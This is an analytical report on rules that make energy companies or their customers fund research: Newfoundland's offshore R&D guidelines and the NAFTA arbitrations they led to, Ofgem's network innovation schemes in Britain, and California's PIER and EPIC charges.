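When companies found oil off Newfoundland in the late 1970s, unemployment in the province was about 15% and output per person was barely half the Canadian average. The provincial government wanted expertise that would outlast the oil, and in 1977 it began requiring oil companies to invest in local research and training. In the Atlantic Accord of 1985, the federal and provincial governments agreed to manage the offshore oil jointly. Nova Scotia reached a similar accord a year later, and the law implementing it also calls for spending on research and training in that province.

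A joint board began regulating Newfoundland's offshore industry in 1986. Before a company could develop a field, the board had to approve the company's benefits plan, which set out what the project would do for local workers and businesses. By law, the plan had to ensure that "expenditures shall be made for research and development" in the province, and for education and training. The law did not specify an amount. In its early guidelines, the board asked companies to describe their programmes and expected spending but set no minimum.

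The investors in Hibernia, the first field, promised in 1986 to support local research institutions and to promote research on problems unique to Canada's offshore environment. The plan for the second field, Terra Nova, was vague, and the board objected that it gave no spending estimate. The board approved the plan in 1997 on condition that the operator report each year what it had spent and what it expected to spend over three years.

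Reported spending soon declined. Hibernia's spending on research and training fell by almost half between 1998 and 2001, and Terra Nova expected to spend only C$300,000 to C$400,000 a year until the end of 2004. The Government of Canada's *Counter-Memorial* (2016), a written defence from the second arbitration, gives these figures. It argues one side of the case, but the figures come from a court judgment and an operator's report. Some decline was natural, since designing and building a platform raises more new technical problems than running one, but the law made no exception for fields that had started producing.

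### The 2004 guidelines

The board showed the operators a draft of new guidelines in July 2003. The industry association opposed it, and in June 2004 the board agreed to wait while the operators looked for an alternative. According to Canada, the operators never put one in writing. The board issued the guidelines on 5 November 2004 and applied them retroactively from 1 April 2004.

For a producing field, the board used Statistics Canada's figures on how much of their revenue Canadian oil and gas producers spent on research. It averaged them over five years and applied the result to the field:

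required spending = five-year industry average × barrels produced × price per barrel

The industry had spent about 0.6% of revenue between 1995 and 2000. Hibernia's revenue from 2004 to 2015 was C$47.867 billion, so at a constant 0.6% its owners would have owed:

0.006 × C$47.867 billion ≈ C$287 million

The field's estimated research spending requirement was about C$24 million a year. Mobil Investments Canada, the ExxonMobil subsidiary that owned 33.125% of the field, would have had to cover C$95 million over the whole period. The actual requirement differed because the board updated the average.

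Basing the requirement on an industry average protects companies from an arbitrary demand, but the requirement falls if producers across Canada cut their research spending. It is also stricter than it looks, because the average covers research anywhere in Canada, while only work in Newfoundland and Labrador counts towards the obligation. A company that already spent 0.6% of its revenue at a laboratory in Alberta would still owe the full amount.

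The guidelines also set spending levels for the exploration and development phases, when a field has no revenue. An operator could propose its own programme instead of following the formula. By 2016, only the investors in Hebron, the fourth field, had done so, committing C$120 million.

Operators applied to the board before starting a project to find out whether the spending would count toward the requirement. Mobil described this in the arbitrations as a burden, but Hibernia's former research manager testified that the operator needed the board's approval before it paid for work it would not otherwise have funded. Mobil also complained when the board stopped giving approvals to Hibernia and Terra Nova for most of 2015. Brazil's electricity companies, by comparison, often waited years after finishing a project to learn whether their spending counted.

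A company that spent too little could pay the difference into a research fund run by the board. It could also provide a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay, which the board could draw on for a research or educational body. In practice, Mobil and its partner in the first case also used later spending to cover earlier shortfalls, as the first tribunal noted in ICSID's *Award* (2015). (ICSID is the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states.)

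The board made compliance with the guidelines a condition of the authorisation to produce oil, although the guidelines were not legally binding in themselves. Operators normally had to renew the authorisation every three to five years, according to ICSID's *Decision on Jurisdiction and Admissibility* (2018). Losing it would have stopped production at a field earning billions of dollars a year, a far heavier penalty than any fine Brazil's regulators have used to enforce research spending.

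The public paid for part of the companies' research through lower government revenue. Eligible research earned federal tax credits, and spending on research and training reduced the royalties that a project owed the province.

### The challenge in the Newfoundland courts

The operators of Hibernia and Terra Nova sued in 2005. They argued that the board had in effect rewritten benefits plans it had already approved, and that those plans required only the research each project needed.

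The trial court rejected the operators' reading in January 2007 because it would let a company meet its duty by spending nothing and reporting that it had spent nothing. The province's Court of Appeal agreed in September 2008, in *Hibernia Management and Development Company v. Canada-Newfoundland and Labrador Offshore Petroleum Board*. It held that the law did not excuse companies that thought existing technology was good enough, and that the board, when it approved the plans, had reserved the power to demand more. The judges also accepted the rule's purpose of keeping residents from remaining "hewers of wood and drawers of water" in their own oil industry. They thought the industry average gave companies reasonable assurance that the board's demands would stay moderate.

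In February 2009, the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal. The board, which had suspended enforcement during the litigation, then began to apply the guidelines, including to the years since 2004.

### The ban on performance requirements

Meanwhile, in November 2007, Mobil and another American investor, Murphy Oil, had also brought a claim against Canada under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which let investors from one member country take another member's government to arbitration.

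The companies first argued that Canada had treated them unfairly by changing the rules after they had invested. All three arbitrators rejected this argument in May 2012 because nobody had promised the companies that the research requirement would stay the same, and the treaty did not guarantee investors a fixed set of rules.

The second argument relied on Article 1106, which banned certain performance requirements. These are conditions that a government attaches to an investment, such as using a minimum share of domestic parts. Governments use them to create local business, and trade agreements restrict them because they shut out foreign suppliers. Among other things, Article 1106 barred governments from requiring investors "to purchase, use or accord a preference to" local goods or services. The article applied only to the requirements it listed and did not mention compulsory research, so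 the companies had to show that research was a service.

Canada made three arguments against this:

- "Services" did not include research, education or training.
- The guidelines did not force anyone to buy locally.
- A company could do the work itself, in which case nobody would be providing it with a service.

The tribunal unanimously rejected all three. It considered research and training ordinary parts of the service sector, and it did not see how operators could spend millions of dollars on them in the province without using local goods or services. It also held that the ban could cover services a company provided to itself.

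The treaty's wording gives Canada's first argument some support. A later paragraph of Article 1106 let governments attach conditions to an "advantage", such as a subsidy, and it listed providing a service, training workers and carrying out research as separate conditions. But the paragraph also shows that the treaty's drafters recognized that governments might require investors to do local research, and they expressly protected that requirement only when it was tied to an advantage.

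The breach depended on the requirement to spend the money locally. Article 1106 protected foreign suppliers, not companies that objected to research spending itself, so a duty to spend 0.6% of revenue on research anywhere in the world would have been much harder to challenge under that article.

### Whether Canada's reservation covered the guidelines

NAFTA let each country exempt existing laws from the ban by listing them in a reservation. Canada had foreseen a conflict and listed the federal law that carried out the Atlantic Accord. A reservation also covered "subordinate measures", meaning regulations, guidelines and similar rules, made under the authority of the listed law and consistent with it.

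The 2004 guidelines met the authority requirement because the Newfoundland courts had already upheld them. The arbitrators disagreed about consistency. Canada argued that the guidelines had to be consistent only with the law itself, while the companies argued that they also had to be consistent with the older subordinate measures, including the benefits plans for Hibernia and Terra Nova.

Two of the three arbitrators sided with the companies. They relied on a note in the treaty that defined a listed "measure" to include its subordinate measures. Comparing the guidelines with the old plans, they wrote that a new method of calculating the spending, higher spending or an extension to the production phase would have been acceptable. But the guidelines tied spending to an industry average instead of each project's needs, raised the amounts substantially and added closer supervision. They concluded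 that these changes together made the guidelines a fundamentally different obligation, which the reservation did not cover.

The third arbitrator, Philippe Sands, agreed that the guidelines were a performance requirement but thought the reservation protected them. Under NAFTA, an amendment to a listed law could not make the law less compatible with the treaty. The treaty set no such test for subordinate measures, and Sands wrote that the majority's version of consistency seemed "plucked out of the air". He also warned that if every new rule had to match the earlier ones, a government that used only part of its reserved power would lose the rest.

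In *From Regulatory Chill to Regulatory Concussion*, published on ABlawg, the legal scholar Nigel Bankes called the dissent "devastating and persuasive". He compared the reserved power to a full box. On the majority's reading, a regulator that first uses part of the power loses the rest, and later rules must fit within what remains. Bankes doubted that any NAFTA country had meant to give up so much. He also worried about other Canadian requirements for local benefits, such as those in northern oil and gas laws and in land-claim agreements with Indigenous peoples.

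The text supports Sands's reading, but the majority had a reasonable concern. Under that reading, the board could have raised the rate from 0.6% to 6% and kept the reservation's protection, as long as Canadian courts found the increase lawful. However, the majority did not set a clear limit either. Mondaq's *Requiring Foreign Investors to Spend Specific Amounts in R&D Violates NAFTA* noted that the majority gave no specific guidance on how to judge consistency in later cases.

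Canada later disputed the ruling's factual basis too. The majority had relied partly on a large increase in required spending, measured against what the companies said they would have spent anyway. Using Mobil's later figures, Canada calculated that Mobil had understated its ordinary spending by 219% at Hibernia and 731% at Terra Nova. That spending had also risen as the fields aged, although Mobil had predicted it would fall. If this is right, the guidelines changed the companies' behaviour less than the majority believed.

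### How much of the research was extra

The companies had asked for about C$66 million, covering losses up to the end of the fields' lives. The majority refused to compensate them for future losses because the size of those losses depended on oil prices, output and the board's decisions. It said they could bring new claims as the losses occurred.

For past years, the companies could recover only what they had spent, or were firmly obliged to pay, because of the guidelines. The case became an unusual test of additionality because it reversed the usual incentive to relabel spending. Mobil and Murphy had to prove that they would not have done the work without the rule. Canada, whose regulator had adopted the rule to increase research, argued that much of the work would have happened anyway.

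The majority reviewed sixteen items of spending and complained that it had no clear baseline. It said that paying the required money into the board's fund would have removed some of the uncertainty. A payment to a fund is easy to identify as an extra cost, whereas a company's own project may also serve its business.

It can be hard to tell whether a company funded research only because of the guidelines. In the second case, Mobil said this was true of a study of how to use Hibernia's gas, but Canada pointed to internal documents suggesting that the study could significantly increase oil recovery. Suncor, which operates Terra Nova, proposed research on controlling hydrogen sulphide, but it had an obvious commercial reason to do so because the gas had forced it to shut two wells.

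In February 2015 the tribunal awarded C$13.9 million to Mobil and C$3.4 million to Murphy for the years 2004–2012, according to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA* page on the case. Interest brought the total to about C$19 million. Canada asked an Ontario court to set the award aside, lost in February 2016 and paid that April.

### The second Mobil case

The award did not end the dispute, because a NAFTA tribunal could order compensation but not strike down a Canadian rule. The board kept applying the guidelines, and in January 2015, before the first award came out, Mobil filed a new claim. It sought C$19.9 million for 2012–2015, according to UNCTAD's *Mobil v. Canada (II)*.

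Canada replied that Mobil had filed too late, because NAFTA gave investors three years from when they first learned of a breach and the guidelines dated from 2004. It also argued that Mobil had already claimed damages for the same years in the first case and failed to prove them. The new tribunal rejected both defences in July 2018. That December it let Mobil extend the claim to the end of the two projects, which was by then expected in 2047.

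Canada also said that nearly half of Mobil's claim was for spending above the required minimum. At Terra Nova, Mobil's share of the obligation for 2012–2015 was C$5.5 million, and Mobil estimated that it would have spent more than that in the ordinary course of business. On those figures, the guidelines did not increase its spending at Terra Nova in those years. The surplus at Hibernia is harder to interpret because the operator had been working off an earlier shortfall, so spending above one year's minimum may have made up for a shortfall in another.

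No tribunal ruled on these points. The two sides settled, and a final award recorded their agreement on 4 February 2020, according to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA* page on the second case. Bond Papers, a Newfoundland blog, put the payment at C$35 million. Mealey's (2020), a legal news service, reported $26.3 million, about the same amount in US dollars. The sum was well above the original claim for 2012–2015, so it probably covered later years too.

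The two cases cost Canada about C$54 million, excluding legal fees, equal to roughly 7% of all research and training spending under the guidelines up to 2025. The federal government paid the compensation, while the province kept the rule and the research done under it.

### Whether an investor could bring the same claim now

An American oil company could no longer bring this claim against Canada. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement replaced NAFTA in July 2020. It still bans requirements to buy local goods or services, but its permanent system for investor claims covers only disputes between the United States and Mexico. Investors who had invested in Canada under NAFTA could use the old procedure until mid-2023.

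The United States government could still bring a case against Canada under the ban, and the panel would have to decide whether Canada's reservations in the new agreement covered the spending rule. Such a case could lead to trade retaliation, but it would not normally compensate the company. Investors from other countries might still have claims under their countries' treaties with Canada, depending on what those treaties ban and what reservations Canada has made.

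### Spending and rules in 2026

The Newfoundland board became the Canada-Newfoundland and Labrador Offshore Energy Regulator (C-NLOER) in June 2025, when it also took charge of offshore renewable energy. The spending rules are now in an appendix to its guidelines on benefits plans. Operators may still ask for a decision on a project before they pay for it.

Companies spent about C$49 million on eligible research and training in 2025. The five producing fields yielded 93.6 million barrels in the year to March 2026, so spending was roughly 52 cents a barrel. At an illustrative price of C$90 a barrel, that would be just under 0.6% of revenue, close to the average on which the board based its original guidelines. The total does not show whether every company complied, because each field has its own obligation and one operator's surplus could offset another's shortfall.

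C-NLOER received 26 applications in 2025–26, worth about C$34 million. Some were for work that other users of the sea could also use, such as weather forecasting, research on glacial processes and databases for offshore wind. Others were for using artificial intelligence to increase oil production, which the operators might well have paid for anyway. Still others were for early childhood education, leadership courses and a science programme for girls, which are not research. The regulator's published total of C$810 million combines research and training, so it overstates the amount of research.

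C-NLOER is better placed to supervise the spending than its understaffed Brazilian counterparts. It had 102 permanent staff in March 2026 and recovered all C$27.1 million of its costs from the industry.

Offshore gas production in Nova Scotia ended in 2018, according to *Canada's Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* (2026), a publication of the oil producers' association CAPP. The association attributes the slowdown in development to cheap gas from elsewhere in North America. The legal duty to spend on research remains, but a percentage of production revenue would now raise nothing in the province.

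Research money from offshore oil in Newfoundland and Labrador will shrink as the existing fields run down, unless new production begins. The Hebron field produced more than half of the province's offshore oil in 2025–26. The regulator offered 36 parcels for exploration that year but awarded none. Equinor was preparing a development application for another field, Bay du Nord.

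## Innovation allowances and competitions for Britain's energy networks

Britain does not set a minimum that its energy network companies must spend on research. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, lets them charge customers for most of the cost, up to a limit, and makes them compete for larger sums. It introduced the first of these schemes in April 2005, when the electricity distributors had almost stopped doing research.

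### How price caps discouraged research

*Electricity Sector Liberalisation and Innovation* (Jamasb and Pollitt, 2009) puts the distributors' combined research spending at £2.1 million in 2003/04. According to Ofgem's *Regulatory Impact Assessment for Registered Power Zones and the Innovation Funding Incentive* (2004), they spent an average of less than 0.1% of turnover on research in the two previous years, compared with 2.5% for British companies in all sectors. One leading research provider was earning 85% less from the distributors than in 1990.

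The price controls can probably explain this fall. The regulator capped each company's charges for about five years at a time. A company that cut its costs kept the savings until the next review, when the regulator lowered the cap and passed the savings on to customers. Competition can't explain the fall, because the distributors were regional monopolies both before and after privatisation.

Suppose a project costs £10 million and then saves £1.5 million a year for 20 years. It saves £30 million in total, but a company that keeps only the first five years of savings receives £7.5 million and loses £2.5 million. If customers pay 80% of the cost, the company spends £2 million and comes out £5.5 million ahead. Customers pay £8 million and eventually save £22.5 million. These sums ignore interest, but Ofgem worked through a similar example with interest and also found that an 80% contribution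 turned the company's loss into a gain.

It is less clear how much invention the country lost. The industry's patenting was already falling before privatisation. Jamasb and Pollitt found that by 2015 the successors to the state-owned companies had stopped producing patentable inventions, and that new research funding had not changed this. But electricity's share of all British patents had not noticeably dropped. The large international equipment makers were patenting more than before, though they did little of this work in Britain.

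Those manufacturers still needed the network companies, because nobody can fully prove new network equipment in a laboratory. The manufacturers told Ofgem that distributors chose equipment mainly on its initial price and had become harder to work with on new products.

### The Innovation Funding Incentive

Ofgem considered several ways to revive research, but a compulsory minimum was not among them. It rejected refunding the cost of successful projects afterwards, because companies would still carry too much of the risk. It also rejected adding a research sum to each company's allowed revenue, because the company could leave the money unspent and report a higher profit. A central laboratory like the one before privatisation might have been cheaper, but Ofgem thought it would respond poorly to individual companies' needs.

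It chose a "use it or lose it" allowance. A distributor could spend up to 0.5% of its revenue on eligible research and recover an average of 80% from customers. It paid the rest itself, and if it did no research it recovered nothing. (Jamasb and Pollitt's 2015 paper gives limits of 90% and 1% of turnover. The 90% may have been the highest rate in a scheme that averaged 80%, but their 2009 paper and a presentation from BIEE (2006), the energy economists' institute, both give 0.5%.)

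The companies chose their own projects. In return they had to publish annual reports and follow a common guide to good practice, and Ofgem could audit them or lower their limits. A smaller scheme, Registered Power Zones, let distributors earn a premium for trying new ways to connect generators to their networks. Ofgem registered each of those projects.

If all 14 distributors used their full entitlement, they could spend about £62 million on research between 2005 and 2010, according to Ofgem (2007). That was roughly £12 million a year, six times what they had spent in 2003/04. Spending rose after the scheme began, and in 2007 Ofgem proposed keeping the scheme until 2015.

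Ofgem's consultants had predicted benefits of £443 million in present value, against a cost to customers of £57 million. They listed about twenty possible improvements to the networks and estimated what each could save, how likely it was to succeed, when companies would adopt it and how long the savings would last. The comparison of benefits with costs depends on the scheme bringing about a substantial proportion of those improvements, and on companies not adopting them without it.

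Electricity North West's *Innovation Funding Incentive* describes a project from this period that tested oil regeneration as a way to keep old transformers in service. The oil that insulates and cools a transformer deteriorates with age, and regeneration cleans it so that the company can keep using it. Electricity North West, the regional distributor, could select the project without winning a competition, count the cost towards its limit and recover most of it from customers. At the average rate, customers would have paid about £80,000 of the cost of a £100,000 study.

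The company concluded that regeneration was the best opportunity to improve a transformer's health index, a score for its condition, and so extend its working life. The incentive paid for research, so treating the company's other transformers had to be worthwhile as ordinary maintenance. This was likely, because postponing the purchase of a new transformer saves the company money straight away. The company would have had less reason to adopt an invention that mainly reduced pollution or helped households more than the network.

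### The Low Carbon Networks Fund

By 2010 distributors expected many more solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars on their networks, and Ofgem was still concerned that price controls favoured quick savings over research. The Low Carbon Networks Fund offered distributors up to £500 million over five years, about five times as much per year as the previous support.

Up to £320 million was for large "Tier 2" trials. The distributors submitted bids each year, and Ofgem chose the winners after an independent assessment. Another £100 million was to reward projects that were well delivered or especially valuable. That left £80 million for small "Tier 1" projects, which the companies selected themselves. The distributors and their partners had to pay part of the cost, and customers paid the rest.

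Ofgem approved about £250 million for 23 large projects and 42 small ones, well under the £400 million available for the two tiers. In a competition, customers pay only for projects that companies propose and the regulator approves, whereas a quota would have required companies to spend the remaining money too.

Jamasb and Pollitt argued that general taxation should pay for such research, rather than the charge on energy bills that Ofgem used. Poor households spend a larger share of their income on energy, so a charge on bills burdens them more, and many of the benefits, such as lower emissions, go to everyone and may take decades to arrive. Jamasb and Pollitt also doubted that a sudden increase in funding would achieve much in the short term, because research capacity takes time to build.

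### What the evaluation found

Ofgem commissioned the consultancies Pöyry and Ricardo to evaluate the fund. They sent questionnaires to distributors, project partners and others in the industry, held discussions with them, and assessed each project. They also drew on two earlier studies of what the industry had learned from the projects. Pöyry's *An Independent Evaluation of the LCNF* (2016) concluded that the fund had raised the distributors' level of innovation from low to moderate, but that they were still bringing the results into their everyday business.

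The benefits so far amounted to about a third of the funding, or roughly £80 million. The case for the fund therefore depended on forecasts. Ofgem published two ranges from the consultants' work, both after subtracting costs and discounting future savings:

| How far companies adopt the results | Net benefit to customers |
|---|---|
| Only the distributors that ran each trial | £0.8–1.2 billion |
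| All of Great Britain | £4.8–8.1 billion |

About five-sixths of the larger benefit came from adoption by companies that had not run the trial. Ofgem's chief executive gave a conference a slightly lower range for national adoption, £4.5–7.8 billion, according to Networks' *LCNF benefits could reach £7.8bn*. The evaluation's summary put future net benefits at 4.5 to 6.5 times the cost of the scheme, or £1.1–1.6 billion on a cost of £250 million. This lower figure suggests that the consultants did not expect most results to spread nationwide.

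The regulator that designed the fund paid for the evaluation, which relied heavily on companies that had received the money. Even so, the consultants criticised the lack of overall coordination between projects. They recommended that distributors publish a joint innovation plan, share more of what they learned and give more attention to failed trials.

### The Network Innovation Allowance and Competition

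In April 2013 Ofgem introduced a system of price controls called RIIO, short for "revenue = incentives + innovation + outputs". It applied first to gas networks and electricity transmission, then to electricity distributors from April 2015. Two schemes covering gas as well as electricity replaced the earlier ones.

The Network Innovation Competition paid part of the cost of large projects. For electricity it offered £30 million a year from 2013, and Ofgem raised this to £90 million for the first two years after the distributors joined. Outside companies could take part if they partnered with a network company.

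The Network Innovation Allowance pays for smaller projects, which companies choose within Ofgem's rules. Ofgem now sets a separate sum for each company after reading its business plan, instead of applying one percentage to all of them. The sums came to £278 million in the second round of RIIO controls, according to the Energy Networks Association, the companies' trade body. That round began in 2021 for gas and transmission, and in 2023 for electricity distribution.

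### The Strategic Innovation Fund

The Strategic Innovation Fund replaced the competition in 2021. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, runs the fund. Independent experts assess the bids, but Ofgem makes the decisions. Project partners normally contribute 10% of the cost. The money comes in three phases, so that Ofgem can stop a weak project before the expensive stage. The figures below, from Innovate UK's *Impact Report* (2026), run to January 2026.

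| Phase | Bids funded | Bids rejected | Awarded | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery (feasibility study) | 176 | 56 | £21.7m | £7.1m |
| Alpha (proof of concept) | 92 | 49 | £41.8m | £21.7m |
| Beta (large demonstration) | 31 | 22 | £204.4m | £174.5m |
| Total | 299 | 127 | £267.9m | £203.2m |

Ofgem approved 70% of the bids but only 57% of the money requested. About one in five completed Discovery projects went on to Beta. At first, companies had to go through the phases in order, on an annual timetable. Since 2023 they have been able to apply directly for Alpha or Beta money, and Ofgem's *Cycle 4 Discovery Funding Decision and Summary* (2026) describes application windows that open every four months.

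A competition gives the regulator much more control over quality than a spending requirement does, but less over quantity. Brazil's strategic calls draw on money that companies must spend on research anyway, whereas a British company that submits no bid owes nothing. Awards from the fund rose from £84 million in the first round to £106 million in the second, then fell to £39 million in the third and £13 million in the fourth. The fifth had reached £25.5 million by January 2026, when the fourth and fifth rounds were still open to bids. Innovate UK suspected that companies had turned to writing their next business plans, and that some were holding projects back in the hope of better terms under the next price control.

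Bidders also favoured work close to their own business. Projects to make the network more resilient reached Beta about twice as often as those on cleaner heating and transport (27.6% against 13.3%). Innovate UK inferred that companies generally propose projects that save the network money, although Ofgem had designed the fund for more ambitious work with wider benefits.

Innovate UK estimates that the current projects could deliver £31.3 billion in benefits by 2050, nearly half of it environmental. It began with the applicants' own forecasts, which it found tended to leave out the cost of putting an innovation into use. It then reduced each forecast in two steps:

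adjusted benefit = forecast × confidence in the method × project maturity

The maturity figure is based on how monitoring officers score each project on matters such as timekeeping and risk management. A project that scores 80% keeps 80% of its forecast benefit at this step. But these scores are a poor measure of how likely a network company is to adopt the result. Only 41% of completed Alpha projects reached Beta, which is still a trial. The £31.3 billion is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

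### Slow adoption, repeated trials and use of the full allowance

The most serious complaint is that innovations are adopted slowly, because much of the predicted benefit depends on adoption. Innovate UK acknowledges that before 2021 successful projects did not consistently spread and customers did not reliably benefit. Ofgem's main response is a £50 million fund for putting proven innovations into use, which is open to ideas from any source. Applicants must also show at an earlier stage how their project could expand. Innovate UK wants each company to name a senior person responsible for adoption.

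The new fund could help when an innovation mainly benefits people outside the network. But when an innovation lowers the company's own costs, customers may pay for the trial and then pay again to persuade the company to use the result.

Innovate UK also reports similar and overlapping proposals. Some repetition is reasonable, since equipment that works in a city may fail on a long rural line. But the network companies serve separate areas and lose little by sharing results, so they should be able to avoid much of it. Ofgem now sets narrower challenges and asks applicants to explain how they build on earlier work. New Innovation Delivery Groups will review past projects and look for gaps. Ofgem is also tightening its reporting rules, in line with a review by the consumer charity Citizens Advice.

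A "use it or lose it" allowance can encourage a company to spend up to its limit, because it gains nothing by leaving money unspent. Having to contribute its own money discourages this, but when customers pay 80% or 90% of the cost, even a mediocre project can be worthwhile for the company. Ofgem has responded by examining each company's request before setting the allowance. The competitive funds have had the opposite problem, with companies leaving much of the money unclaimed.

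### The rules from April 2026

New price controls for gas networks and electricity transmission run from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2031. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025) sets the network companies' innovation allowances at £258.5 million, less than 1% of the £28.7 billion in upfront spending approved for them.

| Company | Network | Requested | Draft | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
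| National Grid | Electricity | 135.0 | 117.5 | 117.5 |
| SHET | Electricity | 25.5 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| SP Transmission | Electricity | 22.5 | 20.7 | 22.5 |
| SGN | Gas | 30.7 | 6.2 | 24.3 |
| National Gas | Gas | 40.0 | 11.2 | 21.5 |
| Wales & West | Gas | 37.9 | 12.2 | 18.5 |
| Cadent | Gas | 21.5 | 18.0 | 18.4 |
| Northern Gas | Gas | 15.5 | 9.7 | 11.9 |

*Network Innovation Allowance for 2026–31, £ million.*

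The electricity companies received 90% of what they asked for and the gas companies 65%. Every company disputed its draft allowance, and Ofgem raised most of the allowances after seeing more evidence, nearly quadrupling SGN's. This process lets Ofgem refuse money that a company can't justify, but it also rewards companies for arguing their case well.

Ofgem has also barred companies from using the allowance for work on hydrogen heating, hydrogen blending or carbon capture. It reasoned that gas customers had already paid for a lot of this research and that the future of gas was too uncertain to charge them for more. Eight respondents to its consultation objected that the change would hold back evidence needed for the move to clean energy.

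The Strategic Innovation Fund has about £500 million for the period, including the £50 million for adoption. The final cost will depend on which projects win, and Ofgem can increase the total. The usual contribution remains 10%, but Ofgem may waive it for the riskiest projects if the benefits go mainly to customers or others outside the networks. It may ask for more when a project carries little risk or benefits the companies. According to Stone's *'Raising the bar'*, the fund's new priorities include faster grid connections for businesses and clean technologies that households can simply plug in.

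Outsiders will be able to propose projects directly to Ofgem in areas where customers would benefit but the networks probably would not. Ofgem will then look for a network company willing to take part, but no company has to accept.

The electricity distributors, for whom Ofgem created the first scheme, remain under their current price control until March 2028, and their next one will run to 2033, according to Oxera's *Ofgem's RIIO-ED3 SSMD* (2026). Ofgem is giving them additional innovation allowances for the last two years of the current control, and it amended the rules for these allowances in its *Decision on Network Innovation Allowance RIIO 2 Governance V4 Update* (2026).

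## Customer-funded energy research in California and New York

Customers of California's three largest private electricity companies pay $185 million a year for energy research through a charge on their bills. A state agency, the California Energy Commission, awards four-fifths of the money. In Britain's schemes a network company has to run each project, but in California outside researchers and start-ups can apply to the agency directly. The state sets the total in dollars, so it does not vary with the companies' revenue as Brazil's obligations do. New York also charges customers for research and has a public body choose the projects.

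### A charge to replace the utilities' own research

According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2011), California's utilities did most of the state's electricity research before 1996, coordinated it through a national institute and recovered the cost from customers. A law passed that year opened the electricity market to competition. Expecting the utilities to cut research to save money, legislators added a charge on each kilowatt-hour that no customer could avoid.

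The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) then stopped the utilities from charging customers for most of their own research, because it thought this income would give them an advantage over new competitors. Research funded by the charge therefore replaced research that customers were already paying for, so the new programme's budget overstates how much research it added.

The Energy Commission ran the programme, called Public Interest Energy Research (PIER). The 1996 law guaranteed it at least $62.5 million a year from electricity customers, and a law of 2000 added $24 million from gas customers. The electricity part reached $77 million by 2011, according to the California Senate's bill analysis *SB 35 (Padilla)* (2011). A later law tied the charge to inflation or growth in electricity sales, which probably explains the increase.

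### What PIER's money produced

PIER funded work on power generation, renewable energy, transmission, efficiency, transport and the environment. It helped bring to market cool roofs, which absorb less heat from the sun. Other projects had little to do with electricity, such as research on salmon habitat and on how climate change might affect where birds live.

The Energy Commission's largest claim concerned efficiency standards for appliances and buildings. Its executive director, Jones (2010), in *California Energy Commission Response to the October 26, 2010 Memo*, told the state Senate that standards based on five research projects would save customers about $1 billion a year. Televisions accounted for 90% of this:

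6,516 million kWh × $0.14 per kWh ≈ $912 million

PIER had paid for a study of how much power televisions use, and regulators relied on it when they set limits. But the first limits had not yet taken effect, and the savings estimate assumed that Californians would replace all their old sets with efficient ones by 2022 and credited the research with the whole saving. Jones argued that regulators would not have had the data to pursue the standards without PIER.

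A month later, the Legislative Analyst's Office rejected this way of counting. It said PIER deserved only part of the credit for the standards, and objected that the Energy Commission was counting savings from standards adopted in the 1970s. The objection about the 1970s standards must refer to a different calculation, because the five projects were all recent, but the objection about credit also applies to the $1 billion. The office concluded that the Energy Commission had not demonstrated a substantial payoff from more than $700 million of customers' money.

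It still recommended that the state keep supporting energy research, with a narrower focus, regular evaluations and an expiry date. Its options included letting the utilities recover research costs again, or leaving the money with them under a public council that would approve their plans. It expected utilities to choose more cost-effective projects because they have to watch their profits. Brazil's electricity companies had similar freedom, and interviews there showed that they favoured projects addressing short-term internal problems.

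Senator Alex Padilla, who had requested the review, said the Energy Commission had "a lot of explaining to do" before he could support an extension, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report criticizes California electricity surcharge program* (2011). The agency declined to comment because it had not yet seen the review.

### From PIER to EPIC

The authority to collect the charge expired on 1 January 2012. An extension needed a two-thirds majority in the legislature, the threshold for a tax increase, and supporters fell short. Governor Jerry Brown had asked the CPUC to continue the programmes under its own powers. In December 2011 it created the Electric Program Investment Charge (EPIC), which began the day the old charge ended. Aldrich's (2014) court opinion in a later challenge, *Southern California Edison Co. v. Public Utilities Commission*, describes how the CPUC designed EPIC.

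The CPUC set the charge at $162 million a year, which matched what customers had been paying for renewable energy and research under the old law. It gave 80% to the Energy Commission, which had experience with early-stage research and no stake in any particular company or technology. The three utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E), received the other 20%. They could spend this money only on demonstrating technology that was not yet commercial, since they owned the networks where the technology had to be tested and might later buy it.

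The rules barred spending on work that someone else was already doing, or that cost more than necessary. Each project also needed a clear link to cheaper, safer or more reliable electricity for the customers who paid. The ban on duplication does not guarantee that the money funds additional work, because a utility can propose something that it was about to do anyway and that nobody else has started. The CPUC has to catch such cases when it reviews the utilities' plans. In 2025 PG&E asked the CPUC to add an objective on making utility operations more cost-efficient. The CPUC refused in February 2026, partly because this looked like "operational support rather than true innovation" (*Decision Adopting Electric Program Investment Charge Strategic Objectives*, 2026).

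### Whether the charge was a tax

Edison asked the state Court of Appeal to strike the charge down. It argued that the CPUC had no power to create the charge, had handed too much authority to the Energy Commission, and had imposed a tax that only the legislature could approve. The tax argument had some force, because the old charge had failed to win a two-thirds majority in the legislature and the CPUC had then imposed a very similar one without a vote. In 2010 Californians had also passed Proposition 26, which redefined many fees as taxes.

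The court rejected all three arguments in May 2014. Aldrich, writing for a unanimous three-judge panel, gave two reasons why EPIC was not a tax. Proposition 26 covered changes in state statutes, and a regulator had created EPIC. EPIC also met the test for a regulatory fee, because it raised no more than the research cost, mainly benefited the customers who paid it, and did not provide general revenue. Edison objected that the research served statewide climate and social goals, but the court said that incidental benefits to the wider public did not turn a fee into a tax.

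The state legislature's lawyers had concluded in July 2012 that the CPUC lacked the authority to impose the charge. The court gave their opinion no more weight than the parties' arguments. It gave more weight to the legislature's actions. Within weeks of the CPUC's decision, the legislature had created a fund for the Energy Commission's share, and in 2013 it wrote spending rules for the fund. The legislature had shown earlier that it could stop such a programme if it wanted to. In 2008 the CPUC set up a climate research institute at customers' expense, and the legislature blocked it three months later.

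A CPUC (2014) press release said the court had upheld the charge "in its entirety". The ruling also gives the research money some legal protection, because a fee that a state uses to raise general revenue becomes a tax. If California diverted EPIC's money to its budget, it would undermine the legal basis for the charge.

### The budget for 2026–2030

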